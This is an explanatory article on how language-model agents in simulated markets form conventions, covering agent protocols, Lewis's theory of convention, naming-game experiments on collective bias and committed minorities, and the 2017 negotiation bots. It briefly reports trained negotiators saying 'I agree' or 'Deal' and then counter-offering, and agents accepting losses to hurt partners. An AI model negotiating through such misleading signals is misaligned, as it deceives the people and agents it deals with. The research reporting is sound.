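# Emergent protocol behaviour among language-model agents that negotiate and pay

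## Protocols, conventions and simulated markets

Emergent protocol behaviour is a shared way of interacting that software agents develop without being given it in their instructions or in the rules of the system they communicate through. These agents run on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and act for buyers and sellers. They ask for prices, make offers, accept or refuse them, and pay. Researchers mostly observe them in simulated markets, where the goods and money are entries in a program. Agents there have sometimes settled on a message format nobody gave them, a habit of splitting the difference between two offers, or a minimum price that no seller undercuts.

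The subject has become practical because companies now connect such agents to one another. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support a single standard for messages between agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) predict that if a standard has no rules about bargaining, whatever the agents happen to do will become normal practice at scale. Judging this prediction requires knowing what the rules cover and what would count as a practice that the agents formed themselves.

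### Agents and the markets they trade in

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads messages and chooses actions, such as making an offer or sending a payment. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the text the model reads, processes its answer, calls outside tools and keeps track of the current state.

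In *Ahoy*, Joshi, Singh and Chopra built agents that can play the buyer or the seller. Each time a message arrives, the software puts the history of the exchange and the list of messages the rules allow at that moment into a prompt. A second, standing prompt holds the rules and the user's goal, such as buying a certain item within a certain budget. The model picks a message and fills in its blanks, and the software checks the result against the rules before sending it. The software does not check whether the price is a good one, which is left to the model.

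The model does not change as it trades. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a fact supplied in a prompt is available for that session but does not alter the model's stored knowledge. Anything that has to last goes into a memory outside the model, and the harness copies it into later prompts. So an agent can adjust to how its trading partners behaved last week only if its prompt includes some record of that behaviour. Bădică and colleagues also contrast these agents with an older generation, whose programmers wrote out the agents' beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A language model's dispositions are in its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so nobody can simply look up whether a model was inclined towards round prices before it began trading.

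A simulated market puts several such agents together. Each gets instructions ("you are selling a lamp; get a good price") and a private value that the others cannot see. This value is usually a reservation price, which is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. The gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices is the surplus, which a deal divides between them. The agents write to one another through a message channel, and a set of actions determines which messages are binding, so a formal offer of 50 can bind an agent even if "I could do 50" in a chat does not. A ledger records who owns what and blocks payments that the payer cannot cover. The experimenter also decides whether agents see no past deals, only their own, or everyone's. Agents that see none cannot learn what the others tend to do.

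Albayaydh and Zhao formalise much the same set-up. Each agent *i* has a private valuation *vᵢ* over the possible outcomes. The agents exchange offers, counter-offers, acceptances and rejections until they reach an outcome *o*, which may be no deal. An outcome is individually rational if every agent values it at least as much as no deal (*vᵢ*(*o*) ≥ *vᵢ*(no deal)). Its efficiency is the sum of the agents' valuations of *o* divided by the largest sum that any outcome could produce.

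Take a lamp whose seller will go no lower than £40 and whose buyer will go no higher than £70. The surplus is £30. At £41 both sides gain, at £69 both sides gain, and the gains add up to £30 either way, so the two prices do equally well on both criteria. Neither criterion picks out a price, and this is one of the places where a custom could do it. (Game theory can sometimes be more definite. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers yields a single division of the surplus, but its bargainers know each other's values and know what delay costs each of them. Agents with private values mostly do not.)

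### What a protocol fixes and what it leaves open

A protocol is a set of rules that fixes which messages and actions an agent may use, in what order, and what each commits its sender to. One example is the Contract Net, from older research on multi-agent systems. An agent announces a task, other agents send bids, and the first agent awards the task to one of the bidders. The protocol fixes this sequence but leaves the agents' designers to decide how much to bid and which bid to prefer.

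Other work from that period tried to standardise meaning as well. The agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL labelled each message by its purpose, such as a query or a commitment, and tied the labels to formal logic. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Message Passing* that these languages were too rigid for open settings because they depended on hand-built vocabularies.

The current standards do less to define what messages mean. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, governs how an agent connects to tools and data, such as a shop's inventory. Agent2Agent (A2A) governs how one agent hands work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation,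 which hosts open agent standards.

A2A standardises four objects: agent cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. An agent card is a file in which an agent's operator lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identity, a history and a state, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. A task can be in one of nine states. It is submitted or working while it is active, it can pause to wait for input or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. The software enforces these rules, so a message to a task that has already ended produces an error. The client sees the other agent's card and the task's states, but not that agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

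An early version of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes negotiation among its aims, but this means agreeing on the form of the exchange (text, files or structured data), not the price. Suppose a seller's agent receives an offer it finds too low. It could reject the task, hold it in the input-required state until a better offer comes, or complete it and deliver a counter-offer as the artifact. The rules allow all three moves, so agents from different firms would still need to arrive at the same interpretation of each.

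Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols on how they handle the transport, format and meaning of messages, and concluded that most handle transport and format far better than meaning. For example, an agent that receives a request for a flight to Springfield gets a well-formed message but has no built-in procedure for asking which Springfield. Agora addresses this gap with a meta-protocol, which lets agents agree on further protocols.

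Separate standards cover payment. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, revives the web's long-dormant status code 402, "Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price and payment terms, and the client sends the request again with a signed payment attached. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, deals mainly with authorisation. A user signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy, so that a merchant or bank can later check that the purchase was authorised. As first published, neither protocol has rules for how two agents negotiate a price, and in x402 the buyer either pays the seller's price or goes elsewhere.

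Agents can behave differently under the same rules, as an auction experiment by Albayaydh and Zhao shows. Agents submitted sealed bids for a single item, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In this format, bidding one's true value is the best policy whatever the others do. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials with each of two models, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most. One model bid its exact value in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3 per cent of trials and otherwise came close. These trials are a small basis for claims about models in general, but they show that the protocol and its incentives did not determine the bids in this auction.

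### Conventions

Agents can still coordinate where the rules don't tell them what to do. The standard account of how this happens comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It starts from coordination problems, in which several combinations of actions would suit everyone and each party has to choose by guessing what the others will choose. One of Lewis's examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rings back, though having the other party ring back would have worked nearly as well.

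A market has problems of this form. Suppose that sellers quote a single number, and that nothing says whether it includes delivery. With 1 for a sale that goes through and 0 for one that ends in a dispute, the payoffs to buyer and seller are:

| | Seller means "with delivery" | Seller means "without delivery" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reads "with delivery" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer reads "without delivery" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

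Both matching cells are equilibria, meaning neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. Nothing in the table makes one better than the other.

In Lewis's first definition, roughly, a regularity *R* in a population's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to *R*, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem that general conformity solves. His later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out clause by clause, adds three conditions. The members must have approximately the same preferences over all possible combinations of actions, some incompatible regularity *R′* must have been able to solve the same problem, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and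 so on. For agents in markets, it is enough to define a convention as a regularity that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it, where another regularity would have worked as well.

People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, which distinguishes it from an instruction, though a practice can be both. American drivers keep to the right, and the police will fine them if they don't. Lewis still counted the practice as a convention, because a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would do so too, despite the police. Similarly, if a prompt tells seller agents to always split the difference, and they would do so whatever the buyers did, then the prompt explains the behaviour and it isn't emergent.

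An individual habit is harder to distinguish from a convention. Ten copies of one model may all concede in steps of £5 because people often did so in the training text. This is training-data recall, the reproduction of a pattern learned in training, and from outside it looks the same as ten agents adapting to one another. The model that always bid its true value in the auction shows individual habit or calculation, because its best bid did not depend on anyone else's.

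An explicit agreement is different from a convention, but it can become one. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood until they agree that each will take one point of the compass. Years later, the men have forgotten the agreement, and one has been replaced by someone who never promised anything. Each man still goes off in his own direction because that way he has the ground to himself. Language-model agents can talk, so they can make agreements easily. If two agents settle in their first exchange that all prices will be in whole pounds, that is already emergent protocol behaviour, since nobody wrote the rule into their instructions or into the protocol. It becomes a convention when it lasts because each agent expects it of the others, including agents that never saw the original exchange.

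Four questions help determine whether a behaviour is an emergent convention: whether it is unscripted, meaning absent from both the prompts and the protocol; whether the agents share it or only one of them has it; whether it was one of several workable options; and whether it lasts because of what each agent expects of the others. The last question is the hardest to answer from a record of trades, and researchers approach it by changing what the other agents do.

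The word "expects" needs some care when applied to a program. On Lewis's strict account, a child who conforms for no reason is not a party to the convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge replied in 1975 that Lewis credited people with too much self-understanding, since a society that believed its language was the only possible one would still speak it by convention. For language-model agents, the workable definition is a minimal one, in which an agent expects a behaviour if its own choice depends on its evidence of how others behave and would change if that evidence changed.

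Lewis's definition also fits a shared price less well than a shared format, because his later version requires everyone to have approximately the same preferences over all the combinations of actions, and a buyer and a seller do not. His examples do include traders who take whatever currency other traders take, and a handful of firms that keep their prices together by following one firm's lead without ever discussing it. The economist Robert Sugden went further and argued that conventions also arise where interests conflict, as when people return favours or respect the claim of whoever already holds a thing. The four questions above follow Sugden's view in requiring mutual expectations but not shared interests. Requiring shared interests would exclude most of what happens in bargaining by definition.

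Whether agents have several workable options is also a matter of degree, as the philosopher Cailin O'Connor has argued about conventions in general. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who cannot communicate often coordinate well above chance by choosing whatever option stands out. The midpoint between two offers stands out strongly, so a market of agents that settles there is weaker evidence of a convention than one that settles, say, three fifths of the way from one offer to the other.

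### The sale of a lamp

An invented sale of a lamp illustrates how conventions could form where a market's rules leave choices open. The seller will accept as little as £40, and the buyer will pay up to £70. The market runs on the Purchase protocol, which Joshi and colleagues use as their example, with two additions. It has a public board for listings and, because Purchase has no message for payment, an action that moves money on the ledger.

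The seller's agent posts "brass desk lamp, £66". The board requires only a description and a number. Either of two pricing practices could sustain itself in this market. If buyers treat every listed price as an opening offer, sellers benefit from listing high to leave room for negotiation. If buyers treat listed prices as firm, a high price drives them away.

The buyer's agent then sends a request for a quote, with a new identification number and the name of the item. The seller cannot quote until it has received both, and its quote must repeat them. The seller quotes £66, and that figure is final for this transaction because a value can never change once an agent has filled it in. Purchase has no field for whether the £66 includes delivery, which is the problem in the table above.

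The buyer now tries to negotiate a lower price, although Purchase has no message for a counter-offer. It can accept or reject the quote, but not both. It rejects the quote, opens a second request under a new number, and writes "brass desk lamp, 42" in the item field. The message is valid because the field takes any text in this market. A seller that has not seen such a request before may take 42 for a model number, while one with a dozen of them in its memory may treat it as an offer. This seller treats it as an offer and quotes £54, halfway between £66 and £42. The buyer accepts and supplies its address. The agreed price is £14 above the seller's limit and £16 below the buyer's.

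The ledger checks that the buyer has £54 and moves it to the seller, but it does not determine when the payment happens. The seller would like to be paid before shipping the lamp, and the buyer would like to receive it before paying, but both prefer either order to a sale in which each waits for the other. Agents in a market could settle on either order, much as people in Oberlin settled on who rings back.

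The rules leave the agents the least choice at the shipping stage. The seller can pass the address to the shipper only after the acceptance supplies it, and the shipper then delivers. After that, the buyer may send a "completed" message reporting its satisfaction. To send it, the buyer needs to know only the identification number, the item and the price, which it has from the quote onward, so the rules don't tie the message to the lamp's arrival. They also don't set a scale for satisfaction. If buyers write "excellent" after every sale that goes tolerably well, sellers who can read those reports have reason to treat "good" as a complaint.

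Suppose two of these patterns spread through the market, with buyers putting offers in the item field and sellers proposing the halfway price. Neither pattern is in the prompts or in Purchase, and each had alternatives. The buyer could have put the offer before the item's name, and the seller could have conceded a third of the gap. Writing 42 after the lamp's name helps the buyer only if sellers treat it as an offer, so if sellers stopped doing that, a buyer that responds to results would stop writing it. The seller's halfway price might depend on similar expectations about buyers, or the model behind the seller might halve the gap with anyone, even a buyer new to the market. The ledger would show the same halfway prices in both cases.

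## How a convention forms through repeated encounters

In the sale of the lamp, writing an offer next to the item's name helped the buyer only because the seller read it as an offer. To study how agents come to share such a reading, researchers use a much simpler exercise called the naming game. Agents are paired at random and earn a reward if they choose the same name. The game comes from 1990s research on the origins of vocabulary, and in 2015 groups of people who played it in a laboratory settled on shared names without anyone directing them. Because the game has no goods or prices, it is easy to see the effect of repeated contact alone.

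### The rules of the naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes the main version with language-model agents. The standard population has 24 copies of one model. At each step the software draws two agents at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's pick. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.

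An agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five encounters. The record lists the letters the agent and its partner chose, the points from each round and the running score. It is empty at the start. The software reshuffles the list of letters for every agent at every step, so that no letter benefits from coming first.

The agents receive little information about their situation. The prompt describes a "multi-round partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which letter Player 1 should choose. It doesn't mention a population, or that Player 2 is usually a different agent from the last one. Agents also get no reward for agreement across the whole group. The researchers checked that the models understood the rules by asking them about payoffs and past moves. Accuracy was above 80 per cent except when the oldest model answered a question that required counting.

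The four models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the whole population came to use a single letter. This happened by population round 15 with three of the models, but took longer with Llama 2. In the group's later work, a population round is as many pairings as there are agents. By that definition, 15 rounds in a population of 24 come to 360 pairings, or about 30 encounters for each agent.

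Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a convention in a similar number of population rounds, even though agents in a group that large rarely meet the same partner twice. Populations that chose from all 26 letters agreed as well.

### Four agents and two names

In a smaller case, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses between two letters, Q and M, based on its record of past encounters. With an empty record, it picks M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. After one encounter, it repeats its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it matched its partner, and switches to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time if it didn't.

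The sequence below is invented, but it uses their measurements. Agents A, B, C and D meet in pairs for three rounds, and each percentage is the chance that an agent with that record makes that choice.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: A meets B, C meets D | M (50.8%) | M (50.8%) | Q (49.2%) | M (50.8%) |
| Round 2: A meets C, B meets D | M (99.0%) | M (99.0%) | M (95.1%) | Q (99.5%) |
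| Round 3: A meets D, B meets C | M (99.9%) | Q (84.1%) | M (100.0%) | M (84.8%) |

In round 1, A and B match on M by chance, though they were almost as likely to match on Q. C and D choose different letters, so each switches to the letter the other used. Three agents are now inclined towards M and one towards Q.

Over the next two rounds, Q passes from C to D to B, but the number of agents holding it stays the same. If agents considered only their latest encounter, this could continue forever, because matched pairs keep their letters and mismatched pairs swap them. Considering earlier encounters as well can change the number of holders. An agent whose only encounter was a failure with M keeps M 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.9 per cent for an agent that matched on M before failing with it. When an agent keeps M after a failure and its partner switches to M, the letter gains a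 holder.

As M becomes more common, more agents have past matches on it and stay with it after a failure, which makes M more common still. By the end of round 3, M fills all six places in A's record and four of the six in everyone else's. A and B had no reason to prefer M when they started, but an agent that joined later would have one, because its partners are likely to choose M.

The result mostly meets the four criteria for an emergent convention. The letter is in neither the prompt nor the rules, all the agents share it, another letter would have earned the same reward, and each agent's choice depends on its evidence of what others do. However, the experimenters gave the agents a motive to coordinate by putting the reward for matching in the prompt, so only the choice of letter came from the agents.

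### Collective bias

A model that treats Q and M alike at first can treat them differently once it has a history with both. In the sequence above, D played M and failed, played Q and failed again, then returned to M with a probability of 84.8 per cent. If the letters were swapped throughout, D would return to Q with a probability of only 45.1 per cent. Across the eight most likely records, the chance of choosing M at the third encounter is 56.3 per cent, and this advantage grows as agents meet others that have already moved towards M.

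All 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3 populations, although single Llama 3 agents with empty records had chosen M slightly less often than Q. M also won in 36 of 40 runs with Llama 2 and in 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven in about 8 per cent of series of 40 tosses. The researchers use the term "collective bias" for a population's preference for one convention that its members do not show when tested alone.

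The same team's next study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), shows that collective bias can be explained by the responses of individual agents. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different records. The researchers extracted a model's choice probabilities for each record, then used them to simulate whole populations without calling the model again. These simulations closely matched runs with live models. The bias is therefore already in a single copy's responses, but a tester has to give the model invented histories to find it, because asking only for a first choice will miss it.

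This second study used GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1, with 11 pairs of socially loaded words in place of letters. In populations of 24, contact between agents sometimes strengthened an individual preference, sometimes created one where individuals had none, and sometimes reversed it. The direction also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models made nearly identical first choices between "her" and "his", but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 populations tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations tended to settle on "his".

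Population size matters too. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with the size of the population from 63 per cent to 72, then 98, then 100. To explain this, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for the limit of a very large population. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with record *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

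where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with record *i* has record *k* after it meets an agent with record *j*. The first term removes the agents that had record *k* before a meeting, and the double sum adds those that have it afterwards. The equation has no random element, so chance matches like the one between A and B drop out of it. Full agreement on either word is a state in which the population could rest. For most models and word pairs, however, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable state, or both are stable and the population's starting point leads to the favoured one.

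Simulations became this predictable at population sizes ranging from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama 3.1 populations never settled for two word pairs.

An early accident can therefore determine the convention in a small group, while in a large one the model's uneven responses determine it before the first encounter. The agents would have earned the same payoff by settling on the losing word, so the outcome is arbitrary in the sense that the definition of a convention requires. But a market with thousands of copies of one model might settle on the same arbitrary convention every time it opened, and an observer could easily mistake that regularity for evidence that the convention was the best one.

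### Committed minorities

If agents follow a convention because of what they expect from others, it should collapse when enough others stop following it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by starting populations in full agreement, with only the established letter in each agent's record. They then made some agents a committed minority that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that made the rest switch.

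| Model | Population | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. The highest figure, 67 per cent, is a majority. The threshold is between 10 and 40 per cent in theoretical models, and was about 25 per cent in an experiment with people. The comparison between language models is rough, because each figure comes from ten runs (three for Llama 3) and the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five. Still, in every case agents gave up a letter that had worked in every encounter they remembered, once enough of their partners had stopped using it. This is the experiment's best evidence that agents' choices depend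 on how others behave.

Thresholds vary just as widely in newer work. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar test on small open-weight models and could estimate a threshold for seven of them. A committed group of 20 per cent overturned the convention in two of these models, but it took 30 per cent or more in the other five. In two further models, even a committed group of 40 per cent failed to overturn it.

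The position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the response tables from the group-size study to simulate 10,000 agents on networks, where each agent meets only its neighbours. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents were in the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they were in the least-connected positions. Markets tend to have well-connected participants, such as a large seller that deals with most of the buyers, so a threshold from a fully mixed population may overstate how secure a market's customs are.

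The network can also change which convention wins. GPT-4o agents that could all meet one another nearly always settled on "she" rather than "he". When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won most of the runs, and all of them at 100,000 agents. Passaro and colleagues also found that sparse networks could make agreement up to twelve times slower.

### The training-data objection

The models in these experiments were trained on a great deal of text about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing outcomes described in that text. On this view, an observer who sees only the agents' choices cannot tell recall of training data apart from a convention that formed during play.

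Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules from the original prompt, ten times each, and asked what theory the set-up resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, but fewer, predicted that play would converge on one option. In the answer that the researchers print in full, GPT-4.1 describes a coordination game and the formation of social conventions but doesn't mention the naming game.

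Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a match, the software reduces an agent's options to the word that matched, which makes further matches on that word more likely without any decision by the model.

The original team answered both points in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend reducing the options as a standard part of the naming game, and add that it can explain agreement within a pair but not between pairs that started with different words. Their group-size study is a better answer than this defence, because nearly all of its populations still agree even though the agents keep a plain record of their last five encounters and lose only the oldest entry, whether or not the agents matched.

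In the reply, the team tested for recall by asking eight models, five times each, whether the prompt described a game against one player or against a population, and every answer was one player. That makes it unlikely that the models were repeating what they had read about naming games, since that literature is mostly about populations. If agents rigidly followed the advice to repeat a successful choice, they would not reach general agreement, because pairs that began with different names would each keep their own. Memorising the outcome of the game also does not explain why a settled population switches to the choice of a committed minority, or why Llama 3.1 populations drift from Q to M unaided.

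Barrie and Törnberg show that the models know the local rule, and a Llama 3.1 agent that repeats a winning letter 99.4 per cent of the time may well be applying it. They don't show that knowledge of the group-level outcome drives the choices, and Bin Tareaf's results count against that. When he asked his models whether they recognised each experiment, their answers did not predict how they behaved in it. The reply to Barrie and Törnberg shows that the path to agreement depends on whom the agents meet and what those partners choose. It can't show that the agents worked out the local rule themselves, and a model that merely continues the pattern in its prompt would also give way to a committed minority.

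Much of the remaining dispute is over the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use it for group-wide coordination that arises from local interactions without a central authority, so under their definition it doesn't matter where the local rule came from. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that the models organise themselves as human groups do, and they suggest an entirely new game as one way to get it. Disguising the names in the existing game would not be enough for them, because its structure would still be recognisable. They concede that people have a version of this problem, since economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others do. They also consider it promising to examine a model's internal workings and to measure how predictable the prompt is to the model, though they leave open whether either method would work for simulations like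 these. For a market, the broader definition used by Flint Ashery and colleagues is more useful, because a buyer who doesn't know the local custom is at the same disadvantage whether the agents invented the rule behind it or remembered it.

A simpler kind of recall casts more doubt on some results. If every copy of a model tends to pick the same name from the start, the copies will agree without learning anything from one another. Bin Tareaf ran the game with 24 agents, ten names and 12 models, and conventions appeared in ten of the models. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his criterion could detect it. He kept detailed records for five of those six, and in each of them the first 20 encounters were all matches on the first name in the list.

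All of those agents had seen the list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, the same five models needed between 75 and 129 interactions and still settled on the same name as before. The shared order had accounted for much of the speed, and a shared bias towards the name explained the result. The agents did adjust to one another somewhat once they could no longer agree instantly because of the order. The first experiment reshuffled its lists, which removed the effect of order but left any shared bias towards particular names. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered Llama 3 the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did every population. Agreement of that kind comes from a bias the agents already share. Researchers can distinguish it from a convention by running the agents without contact.

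Small changes to the set-up can also decide whether agents reach agreement at all. In Bin Tareaf's tests, Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described their persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. A small version of Llama 3.1 never formed one under the standard prompt and always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In their version of the game, one agent proposes a word and the other accepts or refuses it. A higher temperature slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents.

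These replications extend the original finding to more models, but not to the ones that would matter most in a market. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Passaro and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still used response tables from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Every population in these studies also consisted of copies of one model. Agents from different companies would favour different names and react differently to failure, and the "her" and "his" result does not show which word a mixed group would choose or how long it would take.

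### From names to prices

Agents in the naming game have no conflict of interest. Each agent earns 100 points whether they match on Q or on M, so an agent loses nothing by switching. The lamp's buyer and seller both want a sale, but a lower price helps the buyer and hurts the seller. Either could understand a pricing convention and still reject it as a bad deal. Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that even without such a conflict, agents sometimes accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, as if the partner were an opponent. A real conflict of interest might make this more common.

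A price also differs from a name in that its level matters. No agent in the game has private information that makes Q worse for it than M, so copying what has worked for others is always safe. But a seller whose minimum price for a lamp is £40 could end up selling at £35 if it ignored that minimum and copied the going price.

Agents in the game also have to answer whenever the software draws them, and they lose 50 points for a mismatch. By contrast, a buyer who dislikes how a seller does business can leave and try another. That could weaken conventions, because nobody is stuck with a partner who follows a different one. It could also let several conventions survive side by side if agents that share one seek each other out, whereas random pairing keeps exposing the minority to the majority. The naming game is therefore a better guide to whether a quoted price includes delivery, where buyer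 and seller mainly need to give the same answer, than to how high that price will be.

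## How agents agree on a message format or a procedure

Choosing a message format is much like choosing a name in the naming game. A buyer's agent can put the price before or after the delivery date, as long as the seller's agent reads both correctly. Language-model agents can discuss a format and write it down. Earlier negotiating programs couldn't hold that discussion, but training alone sometimes changed the way they wrote. The best-known case is a pair of Facebook chatbots from 2017.

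### Language drift in trained negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls between them. Both agents saw the same five to seven items, but each had private values for them, which added up to 10. They exchanged messages in English, and then each recorded its version of the agreed split. If the records differed or there was no deal, both scored zero.

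The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people doing the same task. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise. Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a program's actions more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. After each practice dialogue, the training software adjusted the probability of every word the agent had written, with the weight

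γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

where *r* is the agent's score, *μ* is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the dialogue and *t* is the word's position in it. The constant *γ*, set at 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end. If an agent scores 8 when its average is 6, all the words it wrote in that dialogue become more likely, including any that made no sense.

This formula has no term for using English, so "Balls balls balls" gets the same reward as "I would like three balls" if it leads to the same deal. An agent needs to keep using English only if its partner understands nothing else. If the partner is also learning, it can adapt as the sender's usage changes, and both can drift away from English. As in the naming game, any word works if both agents use it the same way.

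Lewis and colleagues found that the agents' language diverged from human English when they trained both at once. They therefore stopped training one agent after the imitation stage, and gave the agent still learning another round of imitation after every four reward updates. The language then drifted only a little. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human messages, rose from 5.47 before reward training to 5.86 after it. Part of that rise may reflect changes in what the agent chose to say rather than worse English.

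Even so, the agents came to use some English phrases differently. The most heavily optimised agents often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had picked up a pattern from the human dialogues, where such phrases tended to come at the end and rarely led to more bargaining. The agents may have opened with these phrases to get their offers accepted.

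### The story of the bots that Facebook shut down

Press coverage was more dramatic. Fortune (2026) cites a headline in which the Telegraph said Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) lists others, including one in which the Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

The researchers stopped the drift for practical reasons, not out of fear. The Independent quotes Mike Lewis as saying that the team wanted "bots who could talk to people". A Facebook spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, adding that the system was an experiment and not a product. Dhruv Batra, another member of the team, objected in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) that changing an experiment's parameters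 is not the same as "unplugging" an AI. The timing supports them, since the paper described both the drift and the remedy in June, before the headlines appeared at the end of July. Facebook's announcement of the research also explains why the partner stayed fixed.

It is less clear whether the bots had a working code. Fortune interprets the line "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", which would make repetition a way of counting. The Register thought the exchanges hardly amounted to a language. Lewis and colleagues mention the drift only briefly and don't test whether the altered messages conveyed anything to the other bot. Without such a test, it is hard to tell an efficient shorthand from the repetitive output of a badly constrained network. Unreadable messages alone also don't show that the bots were trying to hide something.

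### Codes that start without any meaning

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested directly whether agents' messages carried meaning. Their agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries under similar rules, but had not been trained on any human language. The agents could be given two channels, one for proposals, which bound the sender if the other side accepted, and one for strings of arbitrary symbols, which committed the sender to nothing and which the receiver could not check.

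Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to negotiate through binding proposals, but they never gave meaning to the symbols they exchanged and mostly repeated a single one. With symbols alone, they achieved 75 per cent of the best possible joint reward, about the same as the 77 per cent they achieved without communication. Agents rewarded for the sum of both shares achieved 99 per cent with symbols, a modest gain over the 95 per cent they achieved without communication.

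The stronger evidence comes from a second program that Cao and colleagues trained to guess the cooperative agents' private values from their messages. It guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time for the agent that moved second, but only 26 per cent of the time for the agent that moved first. Chance alone would give 20 per cent. The agents had divided the work, with the second reporting its values and the first using them to find a good split.

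One game from Cao and colleagues shows how this helps. Two agents divide four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first values the strawberry at 9 and plans to keep it, along with all the cherries. The second values the strawberry at 10 and sends the symbols 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. The first agent then gives up the strawberry, and the joint score rises from 72 to 73.

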